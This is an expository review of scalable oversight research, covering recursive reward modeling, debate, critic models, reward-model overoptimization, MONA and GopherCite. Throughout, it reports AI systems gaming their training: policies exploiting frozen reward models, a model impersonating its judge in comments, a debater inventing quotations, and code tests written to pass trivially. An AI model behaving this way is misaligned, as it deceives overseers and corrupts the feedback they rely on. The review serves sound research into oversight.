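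In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues matched training methods to complexity classes. Imitation covers only P, the problems that people can solve themselves, and ordinary reward modeling covers NP. Recursive reward modeling with $n$ steps covers the $n$th level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for every".

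The analogy shows that a limited judge can supervise answers to very hard questions if the agents play perfectly and the judge always decides the case presented correctly. It doesn't show that people are that reliable or that training produces perfect agents. Suppose half of 100 plans have a fatal flaw, and the helper finds 80% of the flaws. The user approves 60 plans, of which 10, or one in six, are flawed. Training then rewards the planner for plans whose flaws the helper misses, so the share of approved plans that are flawed can rise.

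Leike and colleagues also noted that nearly every statement mathematicians care about can be written with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, and took this as a sign that the method could cover a very general range of tasks. This is weak support, because a question can have the right logical form even if no agent can answer it. Many of those statements range over infinitely many numbers, whereas the comparison with NP requires short proposals and quick checks.

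### Iterated amplification and debate

Many versions of Christiano's iterated amplification split the task itself into parts. A person who wants to know which of two valleys is better for growing grapes might ask an AI system about frost, rainfall and soil, and combine the answers. A new system then learns to produce the combined answer directly. Recursive reward modeling splits up only the judging, and the new agent can reach its answer in any way that earns a high reward.

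*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) observes that agents trained this way can consider ideas no human would produce and can learn long-term strategies. Both abilities could make them more capable, but also more dangerous, than systems trained to imitate people.

In debate, two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's output and a judge picks the winner. A debater is rewarded for winning, whereas a helper in recursive reward modeling is rewarded for helping the user. According to Saunders and colleagues, the shortest versions of the two methods, which have two steps, also need different feedback. In debate, people judge only whether a criticism is valid, while in recursive reward modeling they also judge the original answer after reading the criticism. DeepMind built Sparrow, its 2022 dialogue system, partly as preparation for supervision through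 dialogue.

Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than lying successfully. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a case where this may fail, called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. If there are 100 steps, an opponent who has to guess finds the wrong one 1% of the time, and otherwise the judge sees a long argument that nobody has refuted.

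### Do mistakes grow from level to level?

If each agent in a chain of ten has an independent 5% chance of introducing an undetected error, the chance of at least one such error is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Getting that below 10% would require an error rate of about 1% per agent.

The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since the agents may be copies of one model. If all ten share one blind spot that causes an error 5% of the time, the chance of an error falls back to 5%. But that error affects every level, and no agent in the chain can catch it.

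What happens to an error after it appears matters more than how often one appears. Let $e_k$ be the amount of error at level $k$, and suppose that each level adds one unit and passes on a multiple $a$ of what it inherited:

$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + 1$$

If each level halves the inherited error ($a=0.5$), the total never exceeds 2 units, however long the chain is. If errors pass through unchanged ($a=1$), the total reaches 10 units after ten levels. If each level increases them by half ($a=1.5$), it reaches about 113. Self-correction therefore has to shrink inherited errors consistently, including those that the next agent has a reason to exploit, but it doesn't have to eliminate mistakes.

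Leike and colleagues left open whether this is possible. They suggested using several agents together or training agents to look for and counteract mistakes. They wrote that if the errors stayed bounded, one could argue that the whole chain is aligned, as in a proof by induction, where each case guarantees the next.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI ran the first large test, and errors did build up. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), including Leike, trained GPT-3 models to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared summaries the model had written, and the researchers trained a reward model and a policy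 on this data.

The small tasks saved people a lot of time, because reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one small task.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, its summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. Ratings for whole books were also well below those for any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from step to step.

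For example, in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The model summarised this as a marriage proposal because it had only the passage, but the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. A theme such as slowly growing resentment can also be lost if each hint of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

The experiment tested the method under harder conditions than the 2018 proposal would have. At the upper levels, raters compared a summary only with the summaries beneath it, not with the book, so an invented marriage proposal counted as fact. The researchers thought that letting raters consult the original might have reduced the accumulation of errors, but their models couldn't take in enough text at once. It is hard to keep $a$ as small as a long chain needs if nobody can check the source.

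### Critics that find mistakes

Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested a single level of help. They trained a language model on human-written criticisms of summaries, then asked people to find as many faults as they could in new summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms. They also asked some writers to plant a hard-to-spot flaw, so that there were known faults to look for. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. About 71% of participants' criticisms were valid with help and 73% without, so participants weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

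More than half of the planted flaws still went unnoticed. The study also found that models could often tell a poor answer from a good one without being able to describe the flaw, and the gap between these two abilities did not clearly shrink in larger models. This is a serious limit for recursive reward modeling, because a helper can't give the user knowledge that it can't express.

The critic in that study learned by imitation. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 critic, called CriticGPT, by reward modeling, as the 2018 scheme requires. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. To keep the bugs difficult, OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts.

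Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors and more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The model also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer into marking down good code. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. This is good evidence that a trained helper can improve human judgement on realistic work. Neither study of critics trained the next agent on the improved judgements, so they don't show whether that agent would have learned to write better answers or ones whose faults the critic misses.

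### Judging the steps or the answer

Another way to make judging easier is to score each step of the work (process feedback) instead of only the final result (outcome feedback). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that process feedback is attractive for long tasks because it shows which steps were good, so the learner doesn't have to infer this from one score at the end.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Outcome feedback led to about as many wrong final answers as process feedback and needed less labelling. But correct reasoning required either process feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. Their best results cut the rate of wrong final answers from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%.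 Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

A model can make two mistakes that cancel out, and outcome feedback will reward both. This does little harm in arithmetic, because anyone can check the answer. It matters more when the answer is too hard to check and a judge can assess only the reasoning. But process feedback requires raters to follow every step, and they may mark down a sound method they don't recognise.

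### Debates before a weaker judge

Many early experiments on debate gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Debate sometimes helped, but part of the benefit came from debaters quoting the hidden text. DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), led by Zachary Kenton, added tasks in which the judge could see everything, including mathematics, coding and logic. The judges were language models weaker than the debaters. On these tasks, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge the question directly.

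Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic raised a balanced measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing the proposer alone. In the other two, it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges checked less after hearing the critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern would explain many of the mixed results.

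Human judges may benefit from debate more consistently than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before reading it. A single model arguing for one answer didn't help. The effect on AI judges varied. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant.

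People's accuracy improved, but the final figure was modest. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

### DeepMind's turn to debate

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the goal of amplified oversight as enabling people to give feedback as good as if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. In the paper's example, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify a contract thousands of pages long, but they could quickly judge a flaw that a second AI system had located in a few lines. DeepMind planned to work on debate more than on other methods, because researchers can study its theory before superhuman systems exist and test parts of it on current language models.

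Earlier studies mostly had already trained models argue, but the most informative test so far trains models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used competition-style mathematics problems and kept the known answers out of the debate training, using them only to measure accuracy. A model in the role of "Alice" solved a problem, and the same model in the role of "Bob" criticised the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout as the judge and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

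Without Bob, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between those two alternatives. The stability matters more than the 2.1-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

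Bob also cheated. In early runs its criticisms grew long and it won almost every debate, so the researchers had to limit them to 150 words. Bob still used bold type and emphatic language, and it invented quotations from Alice's solution when the researchers weakened the judge. A word limit that prevents such tactics may also keep Bob from explaining a subtle error. Guan and Hou (2026) report a similar difficulty in *When Debate Fails*. They trained agents on a form of debate designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, and the agents settled into strategies that exploited the judge-like "estimator" or conveyed no useful information.

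The 2026 experiment also has an AI model make the judgement, whereas in the recursive reward modeling proposed in 2018, a user makes it with an earlier agent's help. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post that shares the title *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect today's models to judge the training of their successors, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to judge quickly. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the design. This saves a great deal of human effort, but the outcome then depends on how well the audits catch the judge's mistakes and on the two debaters not colluding to fool it.

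Mathematics suits debate because each problem has one right answer and a critic can point to a false step. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to try tasks without clear answers next, using a more powerful model's verdicts in place of known correct answers. This could show whether debate brings a weak judge's verdicts closer to a strong one's, but it would not detect mistakes that both make.

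## Experiments in games and simulated worlds

Games are a good test of reward modeling because they already have a score. Researchers can black out the score on the screen, train a policy on a learned reward, and then check how many points it earned. They can also simulate a rater with a program that always prefers whichever of two clips earned more points. Comparing simulated and human raters helps separate faults in the method from faults in the judgements. Between 2017 and 2022, DeepMind researchers and their collaborators found that reward modeling worked in games and simple 3D worlds as long as people kept giving feedback during training. When the feedback stopped, some policies learned to exploit the reward model instead of playing well.

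### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues removed clues to the goal other than human feedback. Simulations often restart when a robot falls over, for instance, and the policy can learn from the restart that falling matters. They replaced such endings with penalties that the policy had to learn about from the feedback. Raters then watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them.

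| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning in most games, with large differences between them |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
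| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

The last three tasks had no existing score, which is the situation the method was designed for. The researchers gave the feedback on these themselves, and each robot trick took them less than an hour.

On the robot tasks, policies trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons performed slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward made goals easier to find because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. Human raters sometimes favoured such behaviour deliberately. In Enduro, a policy exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but raters preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy outperformed one trained by the same algorithm on the real score.

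The Atari results were more mixed. Training on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched training on the game score in Beamrider and Pong, but never did in Space Invaders or Breakout. A set of human comparisons was often about as useful as a set of simulated ones 40% smaller. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result from human comparisons came from a single training run, so a difference in any one game could be due to chance.

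Feedback was already cheap. The researchers estimated that labelling for an Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

### Nine games with demonstrations

Comparisons of clips help little if the policy never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross rooms full of traps before earning any points, so two clips of random play usually look equally useless. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues addressed this by first training the policy on expert play.

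An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games, and the policy learned to imitate them. The policy then played by itself, and a rater compared pairs of random 1.7-second clips of its play. The reward model learned from these comparisons, the policy trained on the reward model, and the cycle repeated 500 times. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and 6,300 during training. At the paper's rate of 750 an hour, a person would need about nine hours to make them.

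Most runs used simulated raters. The table gives approximate average scores for the full schedule, in a version that also generated comparisons automatically by ranking the expert's clips above the policy's early ones. The last column gives results for the same learning algorithm trained on the real score.

| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Learned reward | Real score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
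| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues report in the abstract that the method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and that about 1,000 comparisons were enough. Elsewhere in the paper they put the number at eight, all but Private Eye. The abstract also describes play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, meaning better than the demonstrator, who lost at Pong by eight points on average. The policy's average score in Breakout was also higher than the demonstrator's, but scores varied a lot between runs, and Ibarz and colleagues didn't count that game as superhuman.

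Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Without them, the policy made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Enduro, demonstrations lowered performance because the expert played worse than the policy could learn to play from comparisons.

Comparisons record which behavior a rater prefers but not by how much, even when the rater is perfectly consistent. This caused a problem in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, shoots enemies and earns large rewards for bringing divers to the surface. A rater gives the same answer whether the choice is between 100 points and 10 or between 11 and 10, so the reward model had trouble learning how much the divers were worth, and the policy stayed underwater and kept shooting.

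### Why people did worse than simulated raters

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to label clips in all nine games. The contractors' comparisons produced a better policy than simulated comparisons only in Beamrider. In most games the policies were about equally good, but in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge the ones trained on the contractors' comparisons were clearly worse.

Some labels were mistakes. The appendices of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* put the error rate at 5% to 10%. When the researchers added errors at that rate to simulated labels, performance hardly dropped in most games, but it got worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

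The contractors also tried to teach good technique, which caused other failures. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could do well by dropping the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the policy became passive. Contractors who favoured clips of exploration in a promising direction created what the paper calls "reward pits", places where the policy repeated the same fruitless movements.

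The assumption that a machine can learn what a user intends from their feedback failed in these cases. The contractors presumably wanted the policy to win, but they judged each clip by a sensible rule of thumb, and the reward model learned that rule.

### What happened when the feedback stopped

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. This didn't significantly improve the results in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier by giving the new policy good guidance from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse than the original, with its real score collapsing as its predicted reward rose dramatically.

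The frozen model had learned from clips of an earlier policy. A new policy took different routes through the game and reached situations in which nobody had corrected the model's predictions. The models were also less accurate over a second or two than over longer stretches of play. If a model gives reward slightly too early, when the character is about to pick up a key, a policy can collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away.

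Under the normal procedure, a trick that exploits the reward model's errors doesn't last. Once the policy uses it often, it appears in the clips, the rater prefers other clips, and the next version of the reward model scores it lower. The researchers saw temporary dips, in which predicted reward rose while the game score fell, especially when many labels were wrong. But they found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

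This is good evidence for online feedback, one of the remedies that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. Online feedback works only if the rater can recognise the exploit from a short clip, and the policy has to carry out the exploit before anyone can correct it. That is harmless in Atari, but a robot that had to fall off a roof before learning to avoid the edge could be badly damaged.

### Feedback on behaviour that hasn't happened

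Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, showed how a policy could get that correction in advance. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment that predicts what each action would lead to. It then invents sequences of behaviour and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for four kinds of sequence:

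- those on which several copies of the reward model disagree, where a label is most informative;
- those with the highest predicted reward, which may turn out to be reward hacking;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger;
- those least like anything the user has already labelled.

In one test, a policy had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. During training it started in the corner near the goal, so methods that collected feedback only on real behaviour gathered almost no data on the trap. The researchers then moved the start to the opposite corner, next to the trap. Policies trained with those methods failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and its policy never entered one.

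The researchers had designed this task to give hypothetical questions a large advantage, and a program with access to the true reward simulated the user. ReQueST also beat the alternatives in a less contrived car-racing game, but only when its invented scenes stayed realistic. Unrealistic scenes can be very informative, but a person may not be able to interpret them.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested the method with real people. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and the environment model was trained on their recordings. One contractor then spent ten hours watching clips of imagined behaviour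 and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

The method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of those falls were by the contractors. The trained policy ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary policy ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge.

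In another version, the distance between two blocks in the arena determined an ordinary policy's reward. The policy pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which locked its reward at a high value, and mostly ignored the apples. This is the kind of reward tampering Everitt and colleagues had described. Of the methods tested, only ReQueST learned to collect apples in this arena, because the contractor's curves marked contact with the blocks as bad.

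Even here, the researchers had to write part of the reward by hand. The contractor's curves rose as the policy approached an apple, so the policy would have earned the most reward by standing beside one forever. The researchers added a bonus of 100 points when the predicted reward dropped suddenly near an apple, which meant the policy had eaten it.

Rahtz and colleagues pointed out that some dangers arise without warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe in an instant, so there may be no near misses for people to label. They also assumed that people can recognise an unsafe state, and expected that assumption to fail for tampering by more capable systems.

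### Five million marks in a virtual playhouse

DeepMind's largest experiment of this kind added conversation between people and the agent. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues placed a policy in a simulated playhouse, where a person could ask it questions about what it saw or give it tasks, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. Each session lasted five minutes, and people made up their own requests.

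Sessions were too different to compare with each other, so raters compared moments within one session. They watched a recording and marked the points where the policy made clear progress or a clear mistake. The reward model was trained with the same Bradley-Terry formula as for pairs of clips. If a rater marked progress between two moments, the model learned to give the later one a higher value. The reward for each step was the change in this value. The researchers collected 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 sessions, whereas an Atari game needed a few thousand comparisons.

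The researchers first trained the policy to imitate people, then trained it on the learned reward. In live sessions, people judged the policy successful 89% of the time, which was about 93% of the success rate of human players in the same role. On a test of placing one object next to another, learning from feedback roughly doubled the success rate of imitation alone. The researchers also ran two full rounds of feedback and training on a tower-building task, and the policy from the second round outscored people.

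The researchers trained other policies on hand-written rewards for six simple skills, such as counting and lifting. Those policies did well on tests of the same skills but poorly with real people, which supports the 2018 argument that programmed rewards can't capture everyday requests. Feedback improved movement much more than it improved spoken answers. This may be partly because the person in each training session was a recording, so the policy couldn't learn to ask a question and use the reply.

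### How far training can push a reward model

The Atari experiment showed that a policy can overexploit a reward model, but it did not predict when this would happen. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models at OpenAI. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, which gave them a hidden true score for text. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, and trained a language model on the smaller models' scores. They could then check every result against the gold model.

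The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The gain in gold score followed one formula for reranking and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{rerank}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how quickly the true score improves at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Their values differ between the two methods.

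For reranking, the number of samples $n$ determines the distance, because the KL divergence equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, choosing the best of 8 answers gives a gain of 0.80. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 148 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. So a small amount of reranking gets most of the benefit with little risk. The researchers fitted their formula on up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on 60,000.

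Reinforcement learning can move the model much further. Under its formula, the gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point, the model is worse than before training, although its reward model score is still high.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and could withstand more training. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

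They also used the formula to estimate the value of fresh feedback. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$. Adding up the rounds gives

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The last term is the benefit of starting each round with a corrected reward model. At the distance where a single run has lost all its gain, four rounds would give nearly four times the single run's best result. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, which the researchers did not test, but the prediction agrees with the Atari finding that a reward model needs correction as the policy changes.

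The researchers attributed most of the fall in the gold score to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better among the training examples, and the reward model may then keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Random errors alone would not explain the fall, because with simple independent noise the true score would still rise on average with the predicted score, but by less than predicted.

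Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that fit a language model directly to comparisons. Quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's outputs, again rose and then fell with more optimization, and the same formula described the pattern.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, and proposes updating it with information from inside the policy as the policy changes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore can't use their formulas to calculate how much training a given amount of feedback can support.

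The strongest 2026 result on preventing this decline is probably the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which adding a critic kept the policy's accuracy near its peak.

### Plans that a rater can't follow

All the remedies described so far depend on someone noticing the bad behaviour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a method for cases where nobody notices it. The method addresses reward hacks that take several steps, none of which would be enough alone.

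One of their tests was a small grid world in which a camera watched the policy move blocks. The policy was supposed to score with one block, but it could block the camera's view and then score twice. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning still encourages it, because training credits each action $a_i$ with the rewards that come later:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

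MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the sum of later rewards with an overseer's opinion of the action:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. If the overseer sees no good reason to block the camera, the policy gets no credit for doing it, even if the overseer hasn't thought of the trick.

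Both halves are necessary. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains that a short-sighted policy can still learn hacks that are rewarded immediately, and that a policy that plans many steps ahead can work toward approval it doesn't deserve.

In another experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer. If the task were to recognise prime numbers, for example, it could test only primes and submit a program that always answers "yes". With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote much better code, as judged by separate high-quality tests. This held across ten training runs.

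Reward modeling, as proposed in 2018, only required people to judge outcomes. MONA loses this advantage because its overseer has to judge actions in advance, and the policy can't learn a brilliant plan that the overseer fails to appreciate, such as AlphaGo's 37th move. Farquhar and colleagues accepted these drawbacks for future systems whose mistakes could be serious, but did not recommend the method for today's systems. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as a chatbot telling users what they want to hear.

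### From games to language

Raters can compare outputs more easily in language than in these simulated worlds, because a language model can answer the same prompt twice, while no two playhouse sessions are alike.

Outcomes are harder to judge in text than in games. Raters can see in a clip of Pong whether the ball got past the paddle, but they can't tell from a fluent paragraph alone whether its claims are true. A language model can also learn to persuade its raters. The gold-model experiments don't measure this risk because they treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition, which leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation, and gave the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

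Language tasks also have no hidden score that could reveal such a gap. Ibarz and colleagues used Pong's score to discover that their contractors were rewarding the wrong thing. If their only test had been to show the finished policy to the same contractors, the contractors would probably have approved of all the easy hits.

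## GopherCite: answers backed by quotations

A rater who can't tell whether a paragraph is true may still be able to tell whether a quotation supports it. DeepMind's researchers relied on this in GopherCite, a language model they presented in March 2022 that answers questions and quotes passages from web pages as evidence. Raters judged most of its answers reasonable and well supported. On questions designed to attract false answers, however, it did little better than the model it was based on, because web pages also contain slogans, jokes and fiction that it could quote as evidence.

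### The move to language

Most earlier work on alignment concerned agents that act in the physical world. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, a DeepMind paper, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) argued for aligning systems limited to text first. They also thought such systems could do serious harm, which some researchers doubted. A system that can only write has fewer ways to take control of its surroundings, and it can explain itself in ordinary language, provided that its training rewards true explanations. Language models were also improving quickly, and companies can release software faster than robots.

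Deception was one of Kenton and colleagues' main concerns. They called an output deceptive if a person responds to it as though something false were true and the response benefits the system, for instance by increasing its reward. This definition doesn't require intent, but it counts a false statement that doesn't benefit the system as only a mistake. By this standard, reward modeling can teach deception whenever raters prefer a false answer to a true one. They pointed out that a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth, and suggested that a system might need to look up information and cite evidence to refute a lie.

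DeepMind presented its large language model Gopher in December 2021. It had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described developing safe AI as a central motivation. In subtle cases, people need language to tell machines what they want, and methods such as debate and recursive reward modeling need models that can follow a human discussion.

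Gopher also gave false answers confidently. When the researchers prompted it to chat, it answered that Naomi Osaka had won the 2021 US Open (Emma Raducanu had), that nowhere in South America speaks French (French Guiana does) and that $e^{i\pi}+1$ equals 2 (it equals 0). When the user asked whether it was uncertain about any of these answers, it replied that it was not. In DeepMind's announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) listed confident misinformation among the failures that persisted in models of every size they had trained.

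By then, some of the people behind this research had changed laboratories. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI on debate and on the 2019 experiments with language models. He recounts in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team there and later the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, where he and Nat McAleese supervised GopherCite. Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 agenda, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*. He worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, according to *Jan Leike*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. He now co-leads a team at Anthropic. Given these moves, it is not very surprising that DeepMind and OpenAI built very similar systems within a few months of each other.

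Irving explained the choice of task in a podcast interview, Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. At OpenAI he had worked on summaries, because a rater seemed to need only the article to judge one. But a good summary may explain jargon or convert a currency, which takes information that isn't in the article. With GopherCite, people could ask about anything and the system could look up what it needed. Irving also wanted quotations for debate. Every argument eventually rests on facts that the judge can check, and few facts are known to everyone, so quotations would greatly increase the number of facts a debate could use.

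### Why a quotation makes judging easier

*GopherCite*, DeepMind's announcement of the system (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), compared two answers to the question of how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher answered that it hosted them in 1932, 1936 and 1980. A rater who sees only this sentence has to know the history of the Olympics or look it up. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives the years 1932 and 1980, so a rater can check the answer in a few seconds.

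OpenAI's researchers had the same idea for WebGPT, a system they presented three months earlier. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argued that the accuracy of claims is very hard to judge because claims can be technical, subjective or vague. It is easier to write clear instructions for checking whether a source supports a claim. Raters who follow clear instructions agree more often, so the reward model needs fewer comparisons.

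This is a small version of the help that the 2018 agenda wanted agents to give their users, with the model collecting the evidence for its own evaluation. The price is that raters answer a different question. They no longer judge whether an answer is true, but whether a passage convinces them of it. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, the technical paper on GopherCite, asked raters for two verdicts:

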